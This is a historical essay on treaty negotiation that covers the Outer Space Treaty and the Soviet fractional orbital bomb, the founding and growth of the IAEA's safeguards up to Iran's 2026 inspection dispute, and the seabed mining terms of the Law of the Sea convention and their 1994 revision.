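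According to the Office of the Historian, Goldberg reported on 30 November 1966 that the legal subcommittee was still trying to resolve several problems, including the definition of outer space. The committee agreed on a text eight days later without defining where space begins. The General Assembly endorsed it on 19 December, and governments began signing on 27 January 1967. In *Statement by the President Announcing the Reaching of an Agreement*, Johnson (1966) dated progress towards the treaty from his own proposal in May. According to an article reprinted in The Foreign Service Journal (2017), the work took almost ten years, which fits the record better.

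### What the articles provide

| Article | Rule | Earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| I | All states may freely explore and use space, for the benefit of all countries | Resolutions of 1961 and 1963 |
| II | No state may appropriate space or a celestial body by claim, use, occupation or any other means | Resolutions of 1961 and 1963 |
| IV, first paragraph | No weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies or stationed elsewhere in space | Resolution of October 1963 |
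| IV, second paragraph | Only peaceful use of the Moon and other celestial bodies; no bases, weapons tests or manoeuvres there | Antarctic Treaty |
| IX | Due regard for other states; no harmful contamination; consultation before potentially harmful activity | Declaration of December 1963, except on contamination |
| XII | Visits to stations and vehicles on celestial bodies, on a basis of reciprocity | Antarctic Treaty, in a weaker form |
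| XV | Any party may propose an amendment, which binds only parties that accept it | None; a resolution needs no such rule |
| XVI | Any party may withdraw on one year's notice, once the treaty has been in force for a year | None; a resolution needs no such rule |

Under Articles I and II, a state may land anywhere on the Moon and use what it finds there for research, but it cannot turn a landing or a long stay into ownership of the ground. The drafters could simply rule out claims because nobody had claimed the Moon, whereas Antarctica needed a more complicated arrangement to protect the existing claims of seven governments. The drafters did not say who would own minerals taken from the Moon, which states tried to settle in the Moon Agreement of 1979.

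Article IV is stricter for the Moon than for orbit. Soldiers may go to the Moon only for research or other peaceful work, as in Antarctica. In orbit, a state may fly military satellites and even put conventional weapons on them, and a nuclear missile may pass through space on its way to a target. The difference arose partly because the article's two paragraphs have different origins, but it also suited the superpowers' interests. Neither had military activity on the Moon to give up, and both depended on military satellites. Kennedy had told officials in 1962 to explain that "peaceful" did not mean "civilian", so that a spy satellite could count as peaceful.

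The right to visit in Article XII has the same limit. The Space Review found that in 1966 the United States instructed its negotiators to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement. The Joint Chiefs accepted the treaty but warned that the country could not tell whether a satellite carried a bomb. Eight years earlier, Quarles had objected to any Antarctic agreement that the United States could not enforce. The Johnson administration responded to the same worry by arguing that one hidden bomb would not upset the strategic balance, and that a force large enough to do so would need so many launches and so much ground support that the United States would notice.

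Article IX would apply to an experiment like Starfish Prime. It requires a state to consult other countries first if it has reason to believe its plans could seriously disturb their peaceful activities in space. But the state makes that judgment itself, and after consulting it can proceed without anyone's consent. Article XVI allows a party to leave the treaty without giving a reason. The treaty took effect in October 1967, so a government that wanted nuclear bombs in orbit could have given notice in October 1968 and been free to deploy them from October 1969.

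### A bomb that stopped short of a full orbit

On 25 January 1967, two days before the signing ceremony, the Soviet Union carried out its first fully successful test of a missile designed to send a nuclear warhead part of the way round the Earth in orbit. An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 800 miles and falls back in an arc. The Soviet missile flew at about 100 miles until a rocket slowed it and brought it down. It could therefore reach the United States from the south, behind the radars built to detect missiles coming over the Arctic. Time's *The Space Bomb* reported that American experts had tracked eleven such launches since September 1966.

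Defence Secretary Robert McNamara revealed the Soviet tests on 3 November 1967, less than a month after the treaty took effect. He called the weapon a Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS) and presented the name as American, though *The FOBS of War* in Air & Space Forces Magazine credits it to Moscow. According to a newspaper report in the CIA's files, the State Department learned of his press conference only after it was over. McNamara argued that the Soviet Union had not breached Article IV, because the test vehicles carried no warheads and came down before completing an orbit, and because the treaty did not forbid developing weapons.

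The next day E. C. Welsh, who ran the White House space council, objected in a memorandum that appears in the LBJ Library's *Further Thoughts on FOBS* (2025). He agreed that a test without a warhead was lawful, but pointed out that the phrase "full orbit" does not appear in Article IV. He wrote that an object is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to go all the way round, even if someone brings it down early, so a live warhead on such a path would break the treaty. State Department officials made a similar argument internally and lost. On 10 November the department cabled every American embassy that even a test with a live nuclear warhead would not violate the treaty, since the warhead would not complete an orbit.

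Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff offered a better defence in a statement drafted for a senator. He wrote that the treaty's drafters had meant to stop states from keeping nuclear weapons overhead in peacetime as a threat. FOBS would stay on the ground until a war began, like any other missile. This explains the word "station" and why ordinary missiles are lawful, but it does not answer Welsh's point about the words "place in orbit".

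Washington had other reasons for leniency. According to the cable, the United States would not feel constrained by the treaty if it ever wanted a FOBS of its own. Keeny warned that charges the government could not substantiate would damage the treaty's international standing. The Space Review argues that the need for Soviet help in finishing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mattered more than a close reading of the text. The interpretation seems to have lasted. When Vladimir Putin presented a new missile in March 2018 that appeared to follow a similar path, the State Department accused Russia of breaching a different treaty but not the Outer Space Treaty.

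The same file shows officials disagreeing about whether FOBS was any use. Robert Ginsburgh, an Air Force officer on the council staff, suggested that the Soviets could explode a stream of these weapons over American missile fields to keep the missiles from launching until Soviet bombers arrived. Keeny replied that this would take a nuclear explosion every minute or so for up to ten hours, and that submarines could do the job as well. He added that new radars would soon detect a single launch with 90 percent confidence. Ginsburgh answered that 90 percent was not high in strategic matters and that the Soviet choice was "not militarily irrational".

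The Soviet Union deployed the missile in 1968 but kept the warheads in separate storage until 1972, a year after testing had stopped. According to Buono, it never put a warhead in orbit, but he found little sign that the treaty was the reason. A Russian military report of 1991 instead linked the programme's decline to the lack of an effective American missile defence to evade.

### Foresight or an easy concession

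Opinion on the treaty was divided from the start. The *Washington Post* praised the great powers for a "wise decision" to keep military competition out of space, while the *Chicago Tribune* said there was "nothing to gain" from a military base on the Moon. Scholars have also disagreed. Hal Brands credits the treaty with helping make later arms control possible. Walter McDougall called it "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping weapons out of space, and the political scientist Everett Dolman dismissed it as a "slick diplomatic maneuver" that gave the United States time.

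Buono shares some of this scepticism. He writes that the treaty demilitarised space in spirit but not in letter, and did little to slow the development of conventional space weapons in the 1970s and 1980s. But he rejects the view that it was empty, pointing to the hard bargaining over inspection and tracking stations and to the changes that poorer countries won. He also takes seriously the testimony of General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who told senators that world opinion would restrain a state thinking of breaking the treaty. However, Wheeler was trying to get the treaty ratified, and he expected American military efforts in space to increase under it.

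The records support the sceptics on orbital bombs, which neither government needed. The case for foresight is stronger on territorial claims. In 1966 neither side could be sure of reaching the Moon first, and a ban on claims protected whichever of them lost the race. When American astronauts landed in July 1969, the United States was the only country able to occupy any part of the Moon, and it had already given up the right to own it. It might not have claimed territory anyway, since Kennedy had spoken against "sovereign claims" in space in 1961. But if the talks had taken place after the landing, the United States would have known exactly what it was giving up.

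## How the International Atomic Energy Agency was founded and gained its powers

Governments agreed on rules for space while the race to the Moon was still open, but when they first negotiated over atomic energy, in 1946, only the United States had the bomb. It offered to give up that monopoly in return for a degree of international control that no state had ever accepted, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1953 President Eisenhower asked for much less, and his proposal led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which people now suggest as a model for governing AI.

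### The Baruch Plan

An American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded in March 1946 that inspection would not be enough if governments went on running their own atomic industries. It said an international authority would have to own or operate every plant that could produce material for a bomb. In June Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy.

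David Fischer, who helped negotiate the atomic agency's statute and then worked there until 1981, wrote its official history, *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. According to Fischer, the authority Baruch proposed would have controlled the world's uranium and thorium, owned or managed all dangerous nuclear activities, and licensed and inspected the rest. Once it was working effectively, the United States would have stopped making bombs and destroyed those it had. Baruch himself added that the authority should be able to punish violators and that no country should be able to veto its decisions.

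The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite sequence within a week. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, and only then discuss controls. Under Baruch's sequence, the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls worked. The Soviet Union also objected to losing its veto in a body that the West would probably lead. In any case, Stalin had decided a few days after the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki to build his own bomb, and Fischer sees no sign that he meant to stop.

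In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that states report on their atomic programmes and admit inspectors. Fischer finds the proposal similar to the system that most countries accepted twenty years later, except that it would have covered the superpowers too. The United States and its allies rejected the proposal as too weak. The commission gave up in 1949, the year of the first Soviet nuclear test.

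### Eisenhower's smaller request

By 1953 Britain had the bomb as well, and American officials thought it was too late to verify that neither superpower had hidden a stock of weapons. In his speech of 8 December, Eisenhower therefore proposed that the leading atomic powers give some of their uranium and fissile material (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) to an international agency, which would store it and distribute it for peaceful uses. He did not ask to inspect the Soviet Union. He said that states could start his plan "without the irritations and mutual suspicions" that came with any attempt at complete inspection.

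Eisenhower also hoped that the contributions would gradually reduce the American and Soviet stockpiles until neither country could destroy the other in a surprise attack. His government soon played this down, telling Moscow in a note of May 1954 that it did not intend the proposal as a measure to control atomic weapons (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957, *Atoms for Peace*). The United States eventually pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. Meanwhile, the American arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960.

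### From a Soviet refusal to a conference of 82 states

The Soviet government at first insisted that states renounce nuclear weapons before they discussed an agency. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, also warned that the plan would spread weapons material around the world. Gerard Smith, an American official, had to explain to Secretary of State Dulles that Molotov understood the technology better than Dulles did. When the Soviets asked how the United States would prevent the spread of weapons material, the Americans could answer only that "ways could be found".

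In May 1954 the United States told Moscow that it would go ahead with the agency, with or without the Soviet Union. It formed a drafting group with Britain, France, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal, five of which were included because they produced uranium. The eight planned to found the agency first and invite other countries afterwards. Their draft gave most of the power to a Board of Governors with 16 seats, ten reserved for the leading suppliers of technical help, fissile material and uranium, and six elected by the wider membership.

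Countries outside the group protested at the General Assembly. Burma regretted that Asia and Latin America had no part in the drafting, and Indonesia warned against repeating the industrial revolution's division between "haves" and "have-nots". *The Cold War, the developing world, and the creation of the IAEA* (Roehrlich, 2016) found that many developing countries feared "atomic colonialism". In July 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks, and early in 1956 the group admitted it along with Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India.

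India then solved the problem of how to fill the Board. Its delegates divided the world into eight regions and proposed near-permanent seats for the five countries most advanced in atomic technology, plus the most advanced country in each region where none of those five was located. The formula gave seats to the main suppliers and to India, Brazil, South Africa, Japan and Australia. A version of it is still in use.

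The conference on the statute opened in New York in September 1956. The sponsors protected their draft by requiring a two-thirds vote for any amendment, but they still made concessions. Indonesia and Pakistan won the right for the General Conference, in which every member has a seat, to discuss anything within the statute's scope and to decide matters that the Board referred to it. All 82 states present supported the final text, and 70 signed it on 26 October.

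Bernhard Bechhoefer, who had worked on the negotiations for the State Department, wrote in *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959) that "the most significant feature of the negotiations was that they succeeded". Roehrlich, working from archives in several countries, shows that the main disagreement was between the uranium producers and the countries that expected to need assistance, which often formed rival blocs. The Americans and Soviets at times understood each other strikingly well.

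### Help in return for inspection

A state that joined the agency took on only one legal obligation, to pay its share of the costs. If it wanted uranium, a reactor or other help through the agency, it had to promise not to use that help for any military purpose. It also had to keep records, submit reports, admit inspectors "at all times" to the places and people concerned, and let the agency review the plant's design. A state that did without the agency's help did not have to admit inspectors.

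India objected strongly to this imbalance. Its chief delegate, the physicist Homi Bhabha, argued that safeguards on natural uranium would favour countries with their own deposits, since they could run reactors without inspection. He also opposed the rule that safeguards follow the material through each stage of use. If India accepted uranium once, the plutonium from it and any fuel made from that plutonium would also be subject to inspection, and India would never be free of the system. Another clause allowed the agency to take custody of plutonium that a country did not need for its reactors. Bhabha said this would put countries that received help under the control of "23 gentlemen in Vienna", meaning the Board.

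France and Switzerland found a compromise on plutonium, but the safeguards otherwise changed little from the draft. Bhabha was right that the burden was unequal, since the three nuclear powers faced no inspection. But India also had a practical reason to object. It planned to run its CIRUS reactor, a gift from Canada, on natural uranium outside the agency's safeguards. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor.

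A late addition to the agency's statute allowed a state to ask the agency to safeguard any of its own activities. Thailand proposed the clause, probably at American prompting. Some delegates thought it naive because they could not imagine a government asking for inspection, but it later became a legal basis for inspecting the entire civil nuclear programmes of most countries.

### The unused fuel bank and the spread of reactors

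The agency never became the bank that Eisenhower had described. Many members of the US Congress preferred to supply friendly countries directly, so they could choose who received American material. By the end of 1959 the United States had agreements with 42 countries. Uranium also became less scarce, and buyers usually found it simpler to deal with the manufacturer. Fischer writes in *Looking back* that when the agency opened in 1957, it was unlikely to carry out any of the four main tasks Eisenhower had in mind for it soon. The agency has owned a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan since 2019, but only as a backup for countries whose normal supply fails.

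Technical assistance became the main benefit for most members, and it remained tied to inspection. *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?* (Hibbs, 2017) describes a long-standing understanding that funding for safeguards and assistance should grow together. Between 1970 and 1994, the yearly safeguards budget rose from $1.2 million to about $100 million, and the assistance fund rose from about $5 million to about $50 million.

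Critics charged that promoting civil atomic energy gave more countries the means to build weapons. American officials had seen this problem before the agency existed. The official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which Fischer quotes, describes promotion and control as contradictory aims. John Hall, who ran the commission's international division, considered whether the United States should abandon the policy but decided against it, because other suppliers would take its place and care less about diversion to weapons.

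There is evidence for both views. The Soviet Union supplied reactors without inspection, though it required the used fuel back, and France helped Israel build a reactor and a plant to extract plutonium. American restraint would not have stopped either country. But India's test confirmed that a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes could produce material for a bomb, as Molotov had warned. No one can tell from the record how many countries would have gained the same knowledge without Atoms for Peace, or how much later. Hibbs thinks critics exaggerate the agency's role as a promoter. He recalls an East African official who came to one of its seminars hoping for a nuclear power station in ten years and left thinking it would take thirty.

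### How safeguards work

Safeguards resemble an audit of a warehouse. The agency and the state divide each plant into "material balance areas", within which they can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. The operator records each movement, the state reports the totals, and inspectors check them by counting, weighing and taking samples. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. At intervals the operator takes stock, and the inspectors calculate any difference:

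*material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock*

Suppose a factory that makes reactor fuel starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 500 and ships 480. It should have 1,020 kilograms left. If the inspectors find 1,017, three kilograms are unaccounted for, and the inspectors must judge whether measurement error and residue in the pipes can explain the gap.

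Accounting for nuclear material is easiest at a reactor, where fuel comes in solid assemblies that inspectors can count, and hardest at a reprocessing plant, where workers dissolve used fuel to extract plutonium. If a plant handles 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within one percent, the uncertainty is ten kilograms, more than the eight that the agency treats as enough for a bomb. More basically, accounting can show that declared material is missing, but it cannot detect material that a government never declared.

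### How the powers grew

| Year | Change | Scope | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Statute | Agency projects, and activities that states submit | Eisenhower's proposal |
| 1961 | First safeguards system | Reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat | First supply of uranium through the agency, to Japan |
| 1965–68 | Second system | Reactors of any size, then reprocessing and fuel factories | Soviet change of policy in 1963 |
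| 1971 | Comprehensive agreements | All civil nuclear material in states without nuclear weapons that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty | First French and Chinese nuclear tests, in 1960 and 1964 |
| 1997 | Additional Protocol | Wider declarations and access, to detect undeclared work | Secret programme in Iraq; dispute with North Korea |

The agency started with very little to inspect. In 1958 India, with Soviet support, proposed that the agency delay setting up a safeguards division, but the Board rejected this by 17 votes to 6. The same year the United States agreed to let Euratom, the atomic organisation of six Western European states, inspect its own members. This kept the agency out of most of Western Europe until 1978. The inspection rules of 1961 were much weaker than the statute. A government could reject an inspector, choose inspectors' routes and expect at least a week's notice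 of most visits.

The Soviet Union changed its policy in June 1963, when its delegate surprised the Board by declaring that his country had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French participant, attributed the change to better relations with the United States after the Cuban missile crisis. Fischer thinks the main reason was Soviet fear of West Germany's growing nuclear industry, and adds that the Soviet Union may have regretted helping China towards a bomb. Meanwhile, the United States began to require the agency's safeguards on its exports, except those to Euratom. Nearly all its customers objected at first but gave in because they needed American supplies.

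The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, removed much of the link between help and inspection. Any state without nuclear weapons that joined it had to place all its civil nuclear material under safeguards, even if it had received no help. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 were exempt from this requirement, so Bhabha's complaint about unequal treatment still applied in a new form. A committee of 48 states wrote the detailed rules in only eight months, partly because the agency already had inspectors and years of practice. But Euratom's members managed to limit routine inspections to agreed points in declared plants. The agency could request a "special inspection" elsewhere, but it could not force its way in.

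Iraq showed how much this limit mattered. It had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly checked its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors who had been given far wider powers by the Security Council uncovered a large secret weapons programme, some of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. In 1992 the agency's samples suggested that North Korea had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted, and the next year North Korea refused a special inspection.

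In response, the Board approved the model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that accepts it must also report on uranium mines, on research that uses no nuclear material and on factories that make key equipment. Inspectors can ask to enter other buildings at a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there, and can swab surfaces for traces of undeclared work. The protocol is voluntary, and about 140 states now apply it.

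States created mainly the institution in advance, with a Board, a staff and a legal basis for inspection. The agency gained most of its practical power later. Hibbs concludes that dramatic events were critical in persuading states to expand the agency's work, and Fischer observes that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept it at a distance whenever things were going well. The comprehensive agreements are a partial exception. They followed the spread of weapons to France and China but came before most of the countries they covered had a large nuclear industry.

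### Inspection in 2026

The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October 2026 that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the year before, at over 1,400 facilities. He said the agency had drawn conclusions for 179 states, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

Iran is the hardest case. It is a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, so it must legally admit inspectors, but it stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and the agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of that month. They have since returned to the Bushehr power station but not to the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States,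 Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November 2026.

Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, not far below the 90 percent typical of weapons. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) gives this as an estimate for 13 June 2025. The agency has no later figure with which to close its material balance. In November it reported that it could not rule out a diversion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That does not mean it has found one, and Iran denies seeking a bomb.

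The agency accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. A second war began in February 2026. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, has said inspectors cannot enter the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and Iran's conditions are met, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Neither country that bombed the sites is under comprehensive safeguards.

In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. When the Council met to hear Grossi the following month, Russia and China voted against adopting the agenda. They could not veto the agenda because the vote was procedural, but either can veto sanctions, a power Baruch wanted to remove in 1946.

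## The seabed terms the United States rejected and the agreement of 1994

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own or run the world's dangerous atomic plants. In 1982 it refused to join an authority that would license mines on the deep seabed and run some mines itself. Other governments rewrote the terms in 1994 to meet American objections, but the United States has still not joined.

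### Pardo's warning

Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, raised the subject of the deep seabed in a General Assembly committee on 1 November 1967, three weeks after the Outer Space Treaty took effect. The record of his speech in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967) opens with him quoting the complaint of an American congressman, who saw no reason to rush and thought that new legal barriers would deter investors before anyone had the means to mine.

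Pardo answered that existing law made delay dangerous. The 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf gave each coastal state the resources of the adjacent seabed to a depth of 200 metres, and beyond that as far down as exploitation was possible, so advances in technology could extend national claims further out. Shigeru Oda, a Japanese professor of law, interpreted the convention to mean that the whole ocean floor already belonged to coastal states, which could extend their control to the midway line between opposite coasts. Pardo pointed out that this would give millions of square miles to the countries that governed small islands such as Guam and the Azores. He also feared an arms race on the seabed, a danger that states partly addressed in a separate treaty in 1971.

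His figures for mineral wealth came from a 1965 book by John Mero, *The Mineral Resources of the Sea*. Mero calculated that the nodules of the Pacific alone held enough nickel for 150,000 years at the 1960 rate of consumption, compared with 100 years' supply on land. For copper he gave 6,000 years, compared with 40 on land. He thought a company could mine, ship and process a ton of nodules for $28.50 and recover metals worth between $40 and $100.

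Large-scale mining would almost certainly have reduced those values by pushing metal prices down. Mero calculated that an operation large enough to supply all the nickel the United States used would also produce twice as much cobalt and three times as much manganese as the country used. Pardo also foresaw lower prices, and warned that unrestricted mining would hurt countries that depended on exporting metals. He called commercial exploitation "imminent", but nobody had started it when states revised the rules 27 years later.

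Pardo proposed that states treat the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind and set up a "special agency" for it, as Odunton (2012), then head of the International Seabed Authority, recalled. Brazil wanted common heritage to be the cornerstone of a legal regime, while others objected that the phrase had no legal content, according to a 1969 committee record of the UN General Assembly. Claiborne Pell, a senator on the American delegation, was sympathetic, and said in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1774th Meeting* (1970) that he too had worried that advancing technology would bring conflict to the ocean floor.

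On 17 December 1970 the Assembly adopted a Declaration of Principles by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. It declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction to be the common heritage of mankind. The United States voted in favour. The declaration left open who could mine, on what terms, and how states would divide the proceeds.

### Governments already knew who would mine

The likely seabed miners were known while governments were still writing the rules, unlike the winner of the race to the Moon. Pardo had noted that annual American government spending on ocean research and technology had risen from $29 million to nearly $500 million in ten years. In 1978 a consortium of Canadian, American, West German and Japanese companies lifted about 800 tonnes of nodules from the Pacific in a trial.

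The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea, which met from 1973 to 1982, attached a resolution to the convention listing "pioneer investors" who would have early rights to sites. They were France, India, Japan and the Soviet Union, together with four private consortia whose members came from eight industrial countries. To qualify, an investor had to have spent at least $30 million, a tenth of it on surveying its own site. Other developing countries could qualify later.

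The likely losers could also tell who they were. Canada exported nickel, Zaire exported cobalt, and Chile and Zambia exported copper. Delegates could therefore work out which countries a proposed clause would hurt and which it would help, although they did not know how much money was involved.

The industrial countries kept negotiating because the convention covered much more than mining. The U.S. Senate's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (1994) contains the State Department's list of what the United States wanted from the convention, including a 12-mile limit on territorial seas, free passage through straits for warships and merchant vessels, and control of resources out to 200 miles from its coasts. Developing countries, which had a majority at the conference, wanted favourable mining terms as part of the same package.

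### How Part XI would have worked

Many developing countries wanted the Authority to do all the mining, while industrial countries wanted it to do little more than license states and companies. The conference combined the two approaches in a "parallel system", under which the Authority's own company, the Enterprise, would work alongside private and state ventures, as Multinational Monitor (1982) reported. A private company would need a sponsoring state to vouch for it and regulate it, and that state could be liable if it failed to do so.

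An applicant had to propose an area large enough for two mines, divide it into two parts of equal estimated value and hand over its survey data. The Authority would keep one part for the Enterprise or a developing country and leave the applicant the other. Suppose the whole area held nodules worth $10 billion. If a company divided it into parts worth $6 billion and $4 billion, the Authority would take the $6 billion part, so the company would do best by dividing it evenly and keeping $5 billion. The rule meant the Authority did not have to set a price, but it depended on honest data, because a company could make the poorer part look richer and keep the better one. The company also had to pay to explore both parts, so if each survey cost $30 million, it would spend $60 million to get one site.

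The Enterprise would need money and equipment as well as sites. States had to finance its first mine, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts. If it could not buy suitable mining technology on the open market, companies with contracts had to sell it theirs on "fair and reasonable commercial terms". This duty lasted until ten years after the Enterprise began production. A developing country that took over a reserved site could demand technology on the same terms.

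To protect producers on land, the convention limited how much nickel anyone could take from nodules. The limit would apply during an "interim period" that started five years before the first planned commercial production and lasted up to 25 years. The International Seabed Authority reprints the formula, which uses the trend in world nickel consumption over the previous 15 years:

*ceiling = (trend in the year before mining starts − trend in the year before the interim period) + 60% × (trend in the year of the permit − trend in the year before mining starts)*

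If the trend stood at 600,000 tonnes in the year before the interim period and rose by 20,000 tonnes a year, it would reach 700,000 five years later, just before mining started, and 800,000 five years after that. The ceiling in that last year would be the first rise of 100,000 tonnes plus 60 percent of the second, or 160,000 tonnes. The Authority had to reserve 38,000 tonnes for the Enterprise, leaving 122,000 for everyone else. Since no operation could produce more than 46,500 tonnes, there would be room for two mines of the largest size, with 29,000 tonnes left over.

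The formula was much stricter if demand grew slowly. It used a growth rate of at least 3 percent, but the ceiling could never exceed the actual rise in the trend since the year before the interim period. With growth of only 6,000 tonnes a year, the ceiling after ten years would be 60,000 tonnes. After the Enterprise took its share, other miners would have 22,000 tonnes between them, less than half the output of one large mine.

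Companies would also owe money before they sold any metal. The application fee was $500,000, and the annual fee of $1 million began with the contract, so a company that needed ten years to prepare would pay $10 million in annual fees alone. Once it began mining, it could pay either a charge of 5 percent of the metals' value for the first ten years and 12 percent after that, or a lower charge combined with a share of its profits.

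The Authority's 36-member Council would include four large consumers of the metals and four of the largest investors in seabed mining. Its decisions would need a two-thirds majority, a three-quarters majority or consensus, depending on the subject. If every member voted, blocking a decision under the three-quarters rule would take ten votes. The consumers and investors together would have eight, so they would need two more from the land-based producers or the members chosen to represent regions.

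A review conference would meet 15 years after commercial production began. If it could not agree within five years, three-quarters of the parties could adopt amendments to the mining system. Once three-quarters had ratified them, the amendments would bind every party, including those that had not ratified.

### The American act of 1980

In June 1980, before the conference had finished, President Carter signed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act. The act requires American citizens and companies to obtain a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to explore the deep seabed and a permit to mine it. Congress presented it as a temporary measure until the United States joined a treaty. It allowed no commercial mining before 1988.

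The act disclaims American sovereignty over the seabed, and the State Department pointed out in the U.S. Senate document that it also adopts the common heritage principle. Miners had to use American-registered ships and normally process the minerals in the United States. They had to pay a tax of 3.75 percent on a fifth of the minerals' value, or $750,000 on minerals worth $100 million. The money would go into a fund for sharing revenue with other countries under a future treaty.

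This contribution was far smaller than the convention's charges, and the act created no Enterprise, required no sale of technology and set no production ceiling. It also allowed the United States to recognise licences from countries with similar laws. West Germany, Britain, France and Japan soon passed such laws. American companies now had an alternative to the treaty, which strengthened Washington's position in the talks. But a national licence could not guarantee that the rest of the world would respect a company's site. The act is still in force, and companies are again applying for permits under it.

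### The vote and Reagan's objections

President Reagan took office in January 1981 and ordered a review of the position that three earlier presidents had negotiated. A year later he sent the delegation back with six objectives, one of which was that the treaty should set no undesirable precedents for international organisations. The chief American negotiator, James Malone, told Congress in February 1982 that major elements of the mining regime were "not acceptable" (Malone, 1982). The delegation at first seemed willing to compromise, but Multinational Monitor reported that its position had hardened by the end of the seven-week session.

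The conference adopted the convention on 30 April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The Heritage Foundation's *The Law of the Sea Treaty* (1982) recorded that France, Canada and Japan voted in favour, while most of Western Europe and the Soviet bloc abstained. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against it. Turkey and Venezuela were concerned mainly about maritime boundaries.

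Reagan announced on 9 July that the United States would not sign. His statement, published by the Reagan Library (1982), described the convention's other parts as largely consistent with American interests. He then listed the problems with the mining terms:

- They would deter companies from developing the seabed. The ceiling and the charges were the clearest examples.
- The United States and others would not have a role in decisions that reflected and protected their interests.
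- Amendments could take effect for the United States without its approval, which would also bypass the Senate.
- Companies would have to transfer private technology, and national liberation movements might share in the benefits.
- Qualified companies that applied in future would have no assured access to the minerals.

Reagan added that the countries that had voted against the convention or abstained produced over 60 percent of the world's output and paid over 60 percent of contributions to the United Nations. He conceded that demand did not yet justify seabed mining and that nobody knew when it would.

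Other governments shared some of these concerns. In December 1982 the Foreign Office minister Malcolm Rifkind told the British parliament that the mining provisions, including those on technology, were "not acceptable" (Hansard, 1982), and Britain did not sign either.

### The developing states' case

According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, developing countries pressed for the mining terms during a wider campaign for a New International Economic Order, which sought better terms for poor countries in the world economy. Even if the seabed belonged to everyone, a right to mine it or a reserved site would be worth little to countries without the equipment to use it.

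A committee paper of the United Nations conference defended the technology clause on the grounds that technology was distributed inequitably and was partly beyond the control of governments. It concluded that the conference had to bring the owners of technology into a special relationship with the Authority, in which they would be paid for what they sold. The separate argument for the ceiling was that a country such as Zambia could lose much of its export income if metal prices fell, and its people would then be paying for the exploitation of a resource they partly owned.

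Developing countries could also argue that the Americans had already agreed to much of this. In 1976 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had offered to help finance the Enterprise in return for guaranteed access for private companies. On this view, Reagan was reopening a settled bargain after developing countries had given up their demand for a monopoly.

The argument was stronger for some terms than for others. The ceiling would have protected Canada, a rich country, as well as Zambia, and it would have kept metal prices higher for poor countries that imported metals. The technology clause relied on governments to make private companies sell equipment and methods, some of which might belong to the companies' suppliers.

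### What changed in 1994

The Secretary-General of the United Nations began informal talks in 1990. On 28 July 1994 the General Assembly adopted the result by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) cancels whole paragraphs of the convention and prevails wherever the two conflict.

The agreement divides the Council into four voting groups called chambers. Consumers, investors and land-based exporters each have four seats and their own chamber, and the developing countries among the other members form the fourth. The table lists the main objections with the old and new terms. Industrial countries also objected to the funding of the Enterprise, though Reagan did not list it separately.

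| Objection | Term of 1982 | Term of 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on production | Nickel ceiling for up to 25 years | No ceiling; trade rules restrict subsidies |
| Early and heavy charges | $1 million a year from the contract, then fixed rates | Annual fee only once production starts; rates similar to those for mining on land |
| Too little influence | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus in the Council | Consensus first, then usually two-thirds; a majority of any chamber can block |
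| Amendments without consent | Review conference could bind dissenters | No such conference; amendments need consensus in the Council, but still bind all parties after enough ratifications |
| Compulsory sale of technology | Companies had to sell to the Enterprise and some developing countries | Buyers use the open market or joint ventures; the Authority may ask companies and their sponsors to cooperate |
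| Payments to liberation movements | Sharing rules had to consider peoples without full independence | Same wording, but the Finance Committee and Council decide by consensus |
| No assured access | A company needed a separate production permit, subject to the ceiling | The Council must approve a plan its technical commission recommends, unless two-thirds and a majority of every chamber vote against |
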